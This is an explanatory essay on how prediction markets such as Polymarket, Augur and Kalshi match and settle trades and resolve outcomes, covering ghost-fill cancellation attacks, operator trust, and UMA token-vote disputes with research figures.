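Conditional Tokens protects the stakes, but it doesn't find Ana someone who will bet against her. She needs either a list of open offers or a formula that always quotes a price, and whoever controls it has some power over her trades. Designers have tried keeping the list on the blockchain, replacing it with a formula, and letting a company match the offers while a contract carries out the trades. Polymarket uses the third approach, which is fast and cheap but gives the company a lot of discretion. The approach has also let some traders back out of losing bets.

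### Offers on the blockchain

The Augur contracts that went live in 2018 kept their order book on Ethereum. To offer 62 cents a share, Ana would have sent a transaction that locked her stake in a contract. Anyone could then have accepted the offer by sending their own transaction, which would have completed the trade immediately. No company could hide her offer or choose who filled it.

Every new offer, price change and cancellation on such a book costs a network fee. Market makers, the traders who keep offers open on both sides of a market, change their prices constantly. One who updated a buy offer and a sell offer every second in ten markets would send about 1.7 million transactions a day. In *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted about as many for all trades on Polymarket, an average of 1.75 million a day over the year to August 2026. Even at a tenth of a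 cent each, the updates would cost the market maker about $1,700 a day. Rahman and colleagues conclude that an order book is too expensive to run on a blockchain at scale. Augur's second version moved its open offers off the chain.

A public book can also let some traders jump ahead of others. On Polygon, anyone can see the transactions waiting to enter the next block, and validators order them largely by the fee each one offers. If Ana sends a transaction to buy at up to 62 cents while somebody is selling at 60, a bot can pay a higher fee, buy first and resell to her at 62. Rahman and colleagues credit the Princeton group's 2014 design with an early remedy, which collects orders for a short period and executes them together so that being early in the queue gives no advantage.

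Some projects, such as Zeitgeist and SX Network, build the market into its own blockchain. Orders there can be cheap, but traders depend on whoever runs the chain not to halt it or reorder their trades.

### A pool that quotes its own prices

An automated market maker is a contract that holds a pool of tokens and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. The best-known formula keeps the product of the two token quantities constant. It came from Gnosis' research on prediction markets, according to Rahman and colleagues, and later became standard for exchanging cryptocurrencies.

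Suppose Dan splits $1,000 into 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No tokens on the mayor and puts them in a pool. The product of the two counts is 1,000,000, and each token costs 50 cents because the counts are equal. Ana then spends $100 on Yes. The contract splits her money into 100 Yes and 100 No tokens, which brings the pool to 1,100 of each. To bring the product back to 1,000,000, it keeps all the No tokens and 1,000,000 ÷ 1,100 = 909.09 Yes tokens, and sends Ana the other 190.91. She has paid an average of 52.4 cents a token, and the price of Yes has risen to 54.8 cents, the number of No tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the pool.

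Then the local paper calls the election for the mayor, and traders rush to buy Yes from the pool until it costs 99 cents.

| Moment | Yes in pool | No in pool | Price of Yes | Pool's value if the mayor wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan funds the pool | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Ana spends $100 | 909 | 1,100 | $0.548 | $909 |
| Traders react to the news | 101 | 9,950 | $0.99 | $101 |

Dan has lost about $900. Ana made $91 of it, and the traders who reacted fastest made the rest. He would have lost as much if the mayor had lost the election. Trading fees may make up for this in a busy market, but a token that must end at exactly zero or one dollar is risky to leave in a pool. Rahman and colleagues point out that traders can drain a pool after an event faster than its funders can withdraw. The investment firm Paradigm designed a formula that shrinks the amount at risk as a scheduled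 end date approaches, but it doesn't help if the outcome becomes known early.

Polymarket started with a pool and later switched to an order book on its own servers, probably because of the drawbacks of the other designs. There, a market maker can post and withdraw offers in a fraction of a second for free, so Dan could have pulled his offers when the news broke. His $1,000 could also have backed offers in several markets until one of them filled, whereas a pool ties it to one question.

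### One trade, step by step

Polymarket describes its exchange as a hybrid, in which the company matches orders and a contract settles them. A trade goes through these steps:

1. Ana gives the exchange contract an allowance, which is standing permission to move her pUSD when a trade settles.
2. Her wallet signs an order. It names the Yes token and says that she offers 62 pUSD for 100 of them. The order contains no separate price, since the two amounts imply 62 cents. Signing is free and leaves no trace on the blockchain.
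3. Polymarket's server checks her signature, balance and allowance, and adds the order to the book.
4. When a compatible order arrives, the server pairs them and immediately tells both traders that their orders have filled.
5. An operator account, one of several that the company controls, sends the matched orders to the exchange contract and pays the network fee.
6. The contract checks the orders again and moves the coins and tokens. If any part fails, the whole transaction reverts, which means that the blockchain cancels all its effects.

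Besides matching a buyer with a seller, the contract can split tokens to pair two buyers or merge tokens to pair two sellers.

| Match | Orders, for 100 tokens each | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ana buys Yes at $0.62, Carla sells Yes at $0.62 | Ana pays Carla $62 and gets her tokens |
| Minting | Ana buys Yes at $0.62, Ben buys No at $0.38 | The contract takes $62 and $38, splits the $100, and gives each buyer 100 new tokens |
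| Merging | Carla sells Yes at $0.62, Ben sells No at $0.38 | The contract merges the tokens into $100 and pays out $62 and $38 |

Minting lets a new market start without a pool or a bookmaker. Neither Ana nor Ben needs any tokens beforehand. If Ben's bid had already been waiting at 40 cents when Ana arrived, she would have paid only 60 cents, because any difference goes to the later order.

One incoming order can also match several waiting ones. Ana might buy 40 of her 100 tokens from Carla at 61 cents, while the contract mints the other 60 against Ben's 38-cent bid for No. She pays $24.40 for the first 40 and $37.20 for the rest, or $61.60 in all. All three orders settle in one transaction, which saves fees, but if Carla's part fails, Ben's trade fails too.

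### What the signature protects

ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Exchange Smart Contracts* (2022), an audit Polymarket commissioned before introducing the exchange contract, confirms that the contract never fills an order at a worse price than its owner specified. The operator cannot change the token, raise the amount or take Ana's money without delivering what she asked for. These protections depend on the contract checking orders correctly. In the first version ChainSecurity examined, anyone could sign an order at any price in the name of an ordinary account that wasn't theirs, a flaw Polymarket then corrected.

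ChainSecurity nevertheless wrote that operators "have to be fully trusted". They can match orders in any sequence and discard any order. The contract receives only the orders that the operator submits, so it cannot stop the operator from buying at 60 cents and reselling to Ana at 62. Ana cannot prove afterwards that the cheaper offer existed, because the order book was never on the blockchain. The 2022 contract had a function that let an operator trade directly against a customer's order. The 2026 version removed that function but cannot stop an operator from trading through an account that looks like any other customer's.

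The 2026 exchange also took several things out of the message that traders sign. One of them is the fee. ChainSecurity had given a high severity rating to a first draft in which the signature didn't cover the fee, since operators could then always charge the maximum, and Polymarket fixed it by adding the fee to the signed order. According to Polymarket, the operator now sets the fee when it matches the orders. Only the party whose order arrives second pays, and the charge is

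fee = shares × rate × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the price. At a rate of 4 percent, 100 shares at 62 cents would cost 94 cents. The contract enforces a ceiling, which Polymarket gives as 5 percent by default, or $3.10 on a $62 order, and an admin can change it. Ana's signature therefore still fixes her price but no longer her total cost.

The contract no longer receives an order's expiry date either, though traders still send one to the server. Traders can also no longer cancel signed orders themselves by raising a counter on the blockchain. Suppose Ana bids 62 cents each for 100 tokens, hears of a scandal involving the mayor and cancels on the website. The server takes her bid off the book, but her signature remains valid. A dishonest employee who had kept the signed order could match it against tokens that an accomplice had bought at 10 cents, and Ana would pay $62 for something worth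 $10. She could protect herself by pausing her account or moving her money in time. The trade would leave evidence, since the settlement transaction publishes her order with the time she created it, and an accomplice who kept profiting from cancelled bids would stand out.

A corrupt matching operator can reach only money behind orders that traders have signed, at prices they once accepted, whereas Intrade's management could have wired away every deposit. Polymarket also declined to give itself more power. ChainSecurity noted that tokens sent to the exchange contract by mistake would be stuck there until the next trade swept them up, but Polymarket refused to add a function for recovering them because it would introduce "an unacceptably large trust assumption".

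The company's bug bounty, run by the security firm Cantina, pays up to $5 million. Someone who finds a way around the authorisation check can claim a reward, but according to Cantina (2026), a stolen privileged key does not count as a flaw. The contracts rely on the operators' own keys being safe.

### Orders the operator approves in advance

The 2026 exchange also gives the operator a power that could matter more than the others. According to Polymarket's code repository, the operator can "preapprove" an order, after which matches skip the signature check, and can later withdraw the approval.

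How dangerous preapproval is depends on what the contract requires when it approves an order. If it checks the trader's signature then and stores the result, preapproval only avoids repeating the check each time part of the order fills. It would also block one way of backing out of a trade. When a wallet is itself a smart contract, its own code decides whether a signature is valid, so without a stored approval its owner might be able to invalidate the signature after a match.

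If the contract doesn't check the signature, an operator could write an order for any customer who had granted an allowance and take her money by buying worthless tokens on her behalf from an accomplice. The operator would then effectively have custody of that money. The repository's phrase "subsequent matches" fits the harmless reading better, but its summary doesn't state the condition. The repository lists March 2026 audits of the exchange by Quantstamp and Cantina. The code is public, so a programmer can check this by reading one function.

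The answer for this exchange wouldn't cover all of Polymarket. Markets on the newer position contracts settle through a separate contract, which the documentation of the trading software NautilusTrader calls ExchangeV3.

### Trades that disappear

Traders have also abused the gap between matching and settlement, on a much larger scale than the company. Polymarket's server reports a trade as filled a few seconds before the blockchain carries it out. During those seconds Ana's coins are still in her wallet, and under the original design she could move them, which would make the settlement fail. Traders call the result a ghost-filled order because the website has shown a trade that never happened.

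Markets on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over the next five minutes are the easiest to exploit. Suppose Dan bets $60 on a rise just before the deadline, and the server matches him with Ben. Bitcoin falls, and Dan sees this before the settlement reaches the blockchain. He sends his $60 to another wallet and pays a high enough fee for his transfer to go first. Because his original wallet is now empty, the exchange contract cancels the trade. If bitcoin had risen, Dan would have done nothing and collected his winnings.

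Ben's $60 is safe in his wallet, so nobody has stolen from him in the ordinary sense, but he can no longer break even. If he takes 100 fair bets of $50 and wins half, he normally finishes level. If his opponents cancel the 50 he won, he loses $2,500.

According to Chen and colleagues, Polymarket's settlement contracts rejected 1,824,926 transactions between 12 August 2025 and 22 May 2026. The researchers replayed each one to find out which requirement had failed and who could have caused it. In 97.2 percent of cases it was something a user controlled:

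- the balance of coins or tokens in the wallet;
- the allowance given to the exchange;
- the counter that cancelled old orders, which existed only in the original exchange;
- the wallet's willingness to accept tokens.

When someone sends outcome tokens to a smart contract wallet, the wallet runs a short piece of code, and the transfer goes through only if that code accepts it. Attackers installed code that always rejected the transfer or used up the transaction's computing allowance. Some wallets traded normally until the owner switched the rejection on. An attacker with such a wallet doesn't have to act before settlement, because the settlement fails whenever it is attempted.

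The 97.2 percent figure measures how many failures users could have caused, and many of those were surely accidents, such as when someone withdrew money and forgot about an open offer. On average, about 1.2 hours passed between the action that made a settlement impossible and the failure, but the timing varied a lot. Where a wallet had run short of coins and the researchers could find the transfer responsible, 46 percent of the transfers were in the same block as the failed settlement, and 72 percent were in that block or the one before.

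Shen and colleagues tried to count only the deliberate failures, and their estimate of about half is the better one. Their data run to 15 August 2026 and include 2,037,304 failures, of which they attribute 994,196, or 48.8 percent, to cancellation attacks. They checked a sample of 1,527 of these by hand and found none that their software had misclassified. Their rules for emptied wallets and revoked allowances require the trader to have acted after signing the order, but not necessarily after the match, so the count may still include some forgetful traders.

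### How much the cancellations were worth

Chen and colleagues asked what would have happened if the failed trades had gone through. They examined 757,580 failures in which the trader had undermined the order less than a minute before the market's end or at any time after it. In 94 percent of them the trader avoided a loss, whereas random faults would have cancelled winning and losing bets about equally often. Traders avoided $61.3 million in losses and gave up only $380,422 in gains. Among orders undermined after the end, when anyone could see the result, 98 to 99 percent avoided a loss.

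Shen and colleagues estimated the avoided losses at $103.7 million, using a longer period and a wider range of cases. They counted each signed order once, because the server could match the same order repeatedly and the attacker could make it fail each time. Adding up losses by transaction may count some of them more than once.

The two figures show how large the incentive to cancel was, as cancelling cost less than two cents on average. They don't measure what honest traders lost, since many owners placed these bets only because they knew they could cancel them. One account that Shen and colleagues followed let 287 bets settle and won 286 of them, all in five-minute cryptocurrency markets.

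Attackers exploited the gap in other ways. Polymarket pays traders for keeping offers open near the market price. One address collected $4,425.88 from this programme over three days in which its wallet made 466 settlements fail and completed no trades. In a market on a speed-skating race, an attacker used ten wallets to post offers that looked like guaranteed profit to trading bots. When the bots accepted, the attacker cancelled. The bots then had to sell their positions, which the attacker bought with a low bid placed in advance. Those positions later paid out about $4,400.

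Chen and colleagues also identified 64,604 bursts of failures in the middle of active markets, and in 77 percent of them one address caused nearly all the failures. Each burst takes many offers off the book at once, so the next buyer may have to pay a poor price to whoever is left. Prices briefly jumped or dipped in almost two thirds of the bursts with enough trades to tell. The researchers couldn't connect the addresses that caused the failures with the traders who profited, so it is plausible but unproven that someone cleared the book deliberately.

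### What stopped it

At first, Polymarket watched for and banned traders who raised the cancellation counter. Attackers responded by using new accounts and hiding the same instruction inside other wallet transactions, where a simple scan would miss it. Shen and colleagues linked the attacks to 47,441 addresses, about two thirds of which appeared only once. One account funded 24,539 new wallets in five days.

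The April 2026 upgrade removed the counter, but failures became more frequent because attackers switched to wallets that refuse tokens. The new exchange recorded 862,423 failures in its first week, compared with 1,090,017 in the previous eight months or so. Between 11:00 and noon UTC on 4 May, 24.3 percent of settlements failed, which disrupted trading for everyone.

Later that day Polymarket moved its customers to Deposit Wallets. The daily failure rate fell from about 8 percent to 0.3 percent within two days, and averaged 0.04 percent from then until mid-August, according to Shen and colleagues. At the average volume, 0.04 percent is still around 700 failures a day. The company banned active attackers at the same time, so the wallets may not be the only cause of the drop, but earlier bans had never reduced failures nearly as much.

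The Deposit Wallet works because customers' instructions pass through Polymarket's relayer, which can hold back attempts to move coins or revoke allowances between a match and its settlement. Chen and colleagues say that this weakens the original promise of non-custody, and that customers with older accounts may still be able to undermine their own trades.

Other markets have the same gap. Chen and colleagues tested three by placing small orders, waiting for the server to report them as filled, and then making the settlement fail. They succeeded at all three and withheld the markets' names until the companies could fix the problem. Innocent orders in the same transaction as the sabotaged one did not reliably return to the order book. Only one market, which specialises in sports, let an attacker profit directly. It waits up to ten seconds between reporting a fill and settling it, to reduce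 the advantage of fast bots. Ordinary customers cannot cancel during the wait, but anyone who knows how to use the blockchain can keep watching the game and then withdraw the money before the trade settles. Another market replied that it knew of the gap and considered the attack expensive and impractical, which the researchers dispute.

Shen and colleagues found 167 contracts on ten blockchains that had reused Polymarket's exchange design. Marketplaces for digital collectibles have matched orders off the chain and settled them later since 2018 without much trouble. The price of a collectible rarely changes within a few seconds of the sale, but a bet on bitcoin can become worthless in that time.

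### Whether non-custody has to cost this

This kind of ghost fill can't happen on a custodial exchange. The operator matches Ana with Ben and records the trade in the same ledger, and Ana can't withdraw the money behind it because the operator holds it. Polymarket had this problem because it left customers in control of their funds, and its most effective remedy was to take away some of that control. But Polymarket's case doesn't show that every market must choose between trades that reliably settle and customers who hold their own money.

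Stopping Dan from moving his own money for a few seconds isn't custody, because it gives nobody else the power to move it. He could agree in advance to let a contract lock his $60 when he places the order, as Augur's contracts did, and release it when the order settles or lapses. The operator still couldn't take it. Dan would give up the ability to withdraw instantly, which honest traders rarely need in the middle of a trade.

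Polymarket's version of the lock depends on the company's relayer, so the company can also freeze a trader's money. A lock written into the wallet's own code could work without the relayer. The wallet would accept withdrawal instructions only from its owner, announce each one on the blockchain, and carry it out after, say, five minutes. Polymarket's server could stop accepting orders from that wallet as soon as it detected the announcement, and every earlier match would have time to settle. Wallets would also need standard code that always accepts tokens, or attackers would go back to refusing them.

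The delay would annoy people who want their money at once, and a congested network could still hold up settlements for more than five minutes. But both problems seem minor compared with letting the company block withdrawals indefinitely.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that a market could run its own blockchain and match and settle each trade in a single operation. That would close the gap completely, as a pool does, because no trade would ever be matched but unsettled. But if the market's company ran all the machines on that chain, it could reorder trades or stop them altogether, and traders would again need its cooperation to leave.

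## Deciding the outcome, and so who is paid

A dishonest matching operator can cost Ana the difference between a good price and a bad one, but a false report of the election result costs her the whole stake, because Conditional Tokens pays whichever side the oracle reports as the winner.

The contract cannot look up the result itself. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, explains that the computers on a blockchain all repeat each calculation and must arrive at the same answer. If a contract could open a news site, two computers might load the page a minute apart and get different results. Somebody outside the blockchain therefore has to write the outcome onto it, and the contract has to accept it. Programmers call this the oracle problem.

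### A feed, a company or a vote

A published number can decide some questions without anyone having to interpret it. Polymarket uses Chainlink, a network that publishes prices on blockchains, for its markets on whether bitcoin will rise or fall. According to Polymarket, Up wins if Chainlink's average price at the end is equal to or higher than its average over a short window at the start. But a trader can try to move the price of bitcoin just before the market ends, a kind of manipulation for which Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dai, Jia and Yu. Averaging makes this more expensive, because the trader has to hold the price away from its natural level for longer.

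Kalshi's staff decide the outcomes of its markets. They check the source named in the contract, such as a government statistic or a league result, and an Outcome Review Committee decides ambiguous cases, according to Kota. This works for any question that someone can put into words.

One of Kalshi's most disputed markets was on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader by a given date. An air strike killed him on 28 February 2026, and holders of Yes expected a dollar a share. But Kalshi does not let people profit from a death, and under its rules, if he left office only because he died, the market would pay out at the last price before his death. Kalshi applied this published rule but softened the result with its own money, refunding trading fees and promising to cover the losses of people who had bought at higher prices after he died. Some customers sued anyway, arguing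 that the company had not made the rule clear.

The remaining method is to let the holders of a token vote, as Polymarket does through UMA when people dispute an answer.

| Who decides | Questions it can handle | How someone could profit from a wrong answer | What a cheated trader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price feed | Those that come down to a published price | Move the price near the deadline | Very little |
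| Operator's staff | Almost any | Bribe or be an employee | Complain to the exchange or its regulator, or sue |
| Token holders | Almost any | Buy the losing side and control the vote | Hope the platform steps in, or sue it |

AI models could also decide outcomes by reading the rules and the news. Kota gave three models the same search results on 1,189 Kalshi questions, and their combined vote matched Kalshi's ruling 83.4 percent of the time. On the 47 percent of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they matched it 97.9 percent of the time. Two of the models, GPT-5 Nano and Llama 3.3, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so an oracle built today should do better. But whoever chose the model, the instructions and the sources would have much of the power that Kalshi's staff have now.

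### How a Polymarket question gets its answer

UMA calls its system an optimistic oracle, because it accepts an answer unless someone pays to object. Suppose the mayor has just won. Polymarket's *Resolution* gives these steps:

1. Someone proposes Yes and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone who disagrees can put down the same amount. If nobody does, Yes stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
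3. A dispute cancels the first proposal. Someone proposes again, and another two hours start.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's token. People first post evidence in UMA's chat channels for 24 to 48 hours.
5. The token holders vote for about 48 hours. They can choose Yes, No, "too early" or 50-50.

A question that goes through every stage of dispute takes four to six days to settle. The loser of a dispute forfeits the bond and half of it goes to the winner, so a challenger risks $750 to gain $375. A challenger may want this reward or may hold tokens that pay out if the challenge succeeds. In a large market, the tokens are a much stronger motive.

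Votes count in proportion to the tokens each voter has staked, and the winning threshold is 65 percent, according to Liu and colleagues. Voters seal their votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy each other directly. But UMA pays voters who side with the winning answer and penalises those who don't, so someone who expects the biggest holders to vote Yes has a reason to vote Yes whatever happened in the election.

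According to Kota, about 1.5 percent of proposals are disputed. Liu and colleagues sorted the 3,323 UMA votes held on disputes before June 2026 and found that 54 percent ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an outcome too soon, perhaps to be first to the reward. Yes won 25 percent, No won 19 percent, and 2 percent ended in a 50-50 split.

In early December, for instance, people twice proposed Yes as the outcome of a market on whether wallets attributed to bitcoin's inventor would send any coins before the end of 2026. Challengers disputed both proposals, and the market went into final review, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

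The system depends on somebody watching for false answers. A person could risk $750 to propose one in an obscure market in the middle of the night, and if nobody noticed for two hours, it would stand without a vote.

### Fewer people may propose

In August 2025 UMA restricted who can propose outcomes for Polymarket markets. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95 percent accuracy. Anyone can still dispute a proposed outcome. Polymarket's documentation has continued to say that anyone may propose one.

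Polymarket seems to have introduced the whitelist of proposers mainly because of the number of premature proposals, which cost inexperienced people their bonds and could delay a market by four days. *Why the Changes Were Made*, part of PolymarketGuide's independent handbook, adds that Polymarket wanted more control. The new system lets it raise the bond for a big market or shorten the challenge period for a football match. A whitelist also makes a false proposal at night much less likely, since the proposers are few and have a record to lose, but it does not prevent a corrupt vote.

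OpenZeppelin (2025) audited the change and described the new roles. One administrator can replace the oracle's code, and managers can set the bond and challenge period for individual questions.

UMA's contracts for Polymarket's newer markets go further. According to OpenZeppelin's July 2026 audit, Polymarket registers a question and its rules in a contract called OOReporter. UMA's software then opens the question to proposers and sets the reward, the bond and the challenge period. A whitelisted proposer answers. Even if nobody objects, the answer becomes final only when a "resolver", a role that UMA grants, settles it, and the resolver has no deadline.

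A dispute automatically reopens the question, and the market follows the newest round. Token holders also vote on the first disputed proposal, but that vote settles only who gets the bonds.

OpenZeppelin assumed that everyone in these roles is honest and excluded harm by malicious insiders from its audit, which is a normal way to scope one. A trader in the newer markets therefore relies on a short list of people for almost everything except the right to object.

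### What it costs to buy a verdict

In the earlier example, an attacker buys a million Yes tokens at two cents each after the mayor has visibly lost. They cost $20,000 and redeem for $1 million if the oracle reports that the mayor won, a gain of $980,000. The attack is profitable if controlling the vote costs less than that.

The attacker needs 65 percent of the tokens that vote, but buying them is not the full cost, because he can sell them afterwards. He loses only what the token's price drops in the meantime, plus the cost of trading. Write *V* for the value of all the tokens that vote and *d* for the fraction that they lose once people see what happened. Ignoring trading costs, the attack pays if

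gain > 0.65 × *V* × *d*.

With *V* at $20 million, the attacker needs tokens worth $13 million. If the scandal lowers their price by 10 percent, he loses $1.3 million and the attack is unprofitable. If it lowers the price by 5 percent, he loses $650,000 and comes out $330,000 ahead. UMA's protection therefore depends on how far the scandal lowers the token's price, which nobody can know beforehand. The attacker can also use the same votes on several markets at once, which increases his gain much faster than his loss. Someone who already owns a lot of UMA, or who can persuade other holders to join in, doesn't need to buy 65 percent.

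But he can buy a million losing tokens only if people are willing to sell that many, and heavy buying of a hopeless outcome would raise its price and attract attention.

At the end of 2025, all UMA tokens in circulation were together worth somewhat less than $100 million, and only part of the supply votes. Traders had a few hundred million dollars at stake on Polymarket, but no single vote decides all of its markets, so it is better to compare the amounts market by market. Liu and colleagues did this for 3,029 disputed markets. They compared the value of UMA's voting stake at the time with the money at stake in the market when the dispute began, which they took as the most an attacker could gain. In 24 markets, control of the vote was worth less than the possible gain. In the other 99 percent, the stake was large enough to outweigh the gain, but UMA cannot confiscate it from a majority that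 voted falsely, because its rules treat the majority's answer as correct.

### Augur's escalating bonds

Augur tried to make *d* as close to one as possible. Its token is called REP, and its users first stake REP on what happened. Anyone who disagrees can stake more on a different answer, which then becomes the provisional result. Version 2.0 of the Augur paper gives the bond needed to overturn a result as

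bond = 2*A* − 3*S*,

where *A* is all the REP staked on the question so far and *S* is the part already on the challenger's answer.

Suppose Ben has staked 1,000 REP on Yes. Carla needs 2,000 to switch the result to No. Switching back to Yes then takes 2 × 3,000 − 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 REP, and the next two switches take 6,000 and 12,000. The formula always leaves two thirds of the REP on the new answer. If that answer survives, its backers take the other third, or most of it, and earn up to 50 percent. So when a few people stake a lot of money on a false answer, everyone else has an incentive to bet against it.

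If somebody fills a bond of at least 2.5 percent of all REP, Augur forks into separate versions, one for each answer. Every holder then has 60 days to move their REP into one version, and can't move it back. The money in Augur's other open markets moves to the version that receives the most REP.

An attacker with enough REP could win the fork and take the collateral, but his REP would exist only in a version of Augur known to have accepted a false outcome. If traders refuse to use that version, nobody pays fees there and its REP is worth almost nothing. The attacker would then lose nearly all the value of the tokens he used, whereas an attacker on UMA might lose a tenth.

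The threat of a fork is strong only when REP is worth a lot compared with the money at stake. Augur was designed to raise its fees when REP becomes too cheap, but those fees come from traders, and Augur attracted few. Its original developers had moved on by 2022. A new group, the Lituus Foundation, took up the project in 2025 and has concentrated on rebuilding the oracle. A fork would also make ordinary traders wait two months for their money because of other people's dispute, so the design works best if a fork never happens.

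### Ukraine, a suit and 32 bitcoins

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US deal over its minerals before April, with about $7 million traded. Liu and colleagues note that there was no qualifying agreement. Someone still proposed Yes early, and UMA's vote upheld it over challengers' objections. The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* (2026) reports that a single actor with about a quarter of the voting power allegedly forced the result. The actor voted with roughly five million tokens, each worth a little over a dollar.

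A quarter is far short of 65 percent, so many others must have voted the same way. Some may have held Yes tokens, and others may have followed the largest voter to avoid a penalty. Polymarket called the event unprecedented but gave no refunds, because it did not regard the result as a failure of the market.

This is the closest thing on record to the attack in the formula, and it probably did not need anything like $13 million.

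The next dispute was over the word "suit". Traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear one before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in June in a black jacket and matching trousers that many news outlets called a suit, but UMA's voters chose No. Trading reached $237 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Yes seems to me the more natural reading, though a strict definition of a suit might support the voters, and the outcome depended on who decides what counts as credible reporting about clothes. In June 2026 a similar dispute, over whether an interim agreement was "permanent", held up a $345 million market on peace with Iran, according to Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (2026).

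The third case is harder to excuse. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds a very large amount of bitcoin, and Polymarket ran a market on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Cross (2026), in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, describes what followed. The market was still open, and the price of Yes rose to 81 percent within hours. Polymarket then added a note to the rules: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes fell to almost nothing. A trader who had bought heavily after the filing said he lost $500,000.

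Under the rules, the question was whether Strategy *sells* bitcoin by the deadline, and it did. The argument for No is that the rules named information from the company and blockchain data as the main sources, and neither had shown a sale before the deadline. But if the news also had to arrive in time, Polymarket could have closed the market at midnight, when there was no news. Under Polymarket's own documentation, a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question", and this one clearly came close to doing so.

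UMA's voters upheld No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Voters are supposed to take clarifications into account, so many may have felt they had no choice. In an earlier market about a conversation between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, dozens of voters changed their votes after Polymarket issued a clarification. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported in July that a lawsuit alleges people can manipulate the resolution process.

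The Defiant reports that people traded more than $60 million on the Strategy question, while Cross reports $175.2 million. Polymarket ran the same question with two later deadlines, both of which resolved Yes, so the larger figure may cover the whole series. Neither figure shows how much money changed hands as a result of the ruling, because volume counts a token each time someone trades it. The collateral behind a market is usually much smaller.

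### Voters with money on the result

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a stake in the disputed market (Chepkova 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

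Having an account isn't wrongdoing, and a voter with $20 on the result is unlikely to lie for it. The one-in-five figure doesn't show how large the stakes were. But it covers only the accounts that reporters could link to voters, and a voter who intends to cheat would use a wallet that nobody can connect to him. I treat the figure as a minimum for how often voters had a stake, and as very weak evidence about how often the stake changed a vote.

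According to Cross, Bloomberg found that nine wallets cast about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket questions over three years, and nearly always voted together and won. That could mean collusion, but nine careful people who kept agreeing that a proposal was too early would produce the same pattern.

The conflict of interest is clearer at UMA.rocks, a group that votes with tokens other holders have delegated to it. The trader Domer described it as a collection of Polymarket traders who vote on markets they have bet in. UMA.rocks later removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of manipulation. Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had positions in, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, because people who follow a question closely tend to have bet on it, and someone with nothing at stake has little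 reason to spend an hour on the legal status of a ceasefire. Courts also have trouble finding people who are both informed and impartial, but they don't let the parties decide the case.

Polymarket replies that only 0.2 percent of its contracts reach a vote. I don't doubt the number, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. The Journal counted more than 1,150 disputed markets between January and the middle of May. If those are 0.2 percent, then Polymarket had about 575,000 contracts in that time, and a large share of them were probably five-minute price markets that a price feed settles and nobody could vote on. The rate for questions that need judgement must be higher. Disputes are also more common where a lot of money depends on an unclear rule.

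Polymarket has said that improvements are coming. It was working with Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, to replace the present process, but Bloomberg reported that the project was on hold. According to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* (2026), a planned Polymarket token is expected to play a part in disputes. A new token would help only if it had different holders or came with real penalties.

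### Making false votes expensive

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published a design that would supply the penalties. It keeps proposals, challenges and a token vote, and adds a second tier above the vote.

When someone disputes an answer, the system estimates the most an attacker could gain (π), for example from the money at stake. Before the vote can go ahead, voters must commit at least π ÷ α of their own tokens to this market, where α is the share of votes needed to win. With $1 million at stake and a threshold of 65 percent, that is about $1.54 million. An attacker would need 65 percent of it, or $1 million, and if caught would lose all of it, which is at least as much as he could gain.

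The same tokens may back several markets, which can make it profitable to cheat in more than one at once. Suppose Dan has $1 million of tokens and is the only voter in two markets, each worth $650,000 to an attacker. To cheat in one, he would have to risk $650,000 to steal $650,000. If he cheats in both, he gains $1.3 million but has only $1 million to lose. To prevent this, the design gives each voter a share of each market's requirement, in proportion to the tokens committed there, and no voter's shares may add up to more than his tokens. As the only voter, Dan would carry the full requirement of both markets, a total of $2 million, so one market has to wait or find more voters. The paper proves that if every market and every voter passes these checks, no group of voters can profit from false results in any combination of markets.

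After the vote, winners get their money at once, but the voters' tokens stay locked for a period, which was 48 hours in the simulation. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to the second tier, which decides whether the vote was false. If it was, the result still stands, but the voters lose their tokens, which are used to compensate the cheated traders.

Voters will also stay away if the share of the reward they expect isn't worth the time it takes to check a question. Liu and colleagues calculated the reward needed to attract enough stake for each disputed Polymarket market, except the 24 that UMA's whole stake could not cover.

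| Average cost of checking a question | What it represents | Reward that was enough for 99% of markets |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | An AI model does the search | About $20 |
| $1 | Five minutes of a person's time | About $120 |
| $4 | Twenty minutes of a person's time | About $480 |

All three are below the $750 that the loser of a single dispute forfeits. The costs are assumptions, since voting records don't show how long people spent, and some of the Polymarket disputes must have taken more than twenty minutes to understand. The rewards are low because one or two big holders often have enough stake for a market. Unlike UMA, the design can work with concentrated voting, as long as the big holders really would lose their tokens.

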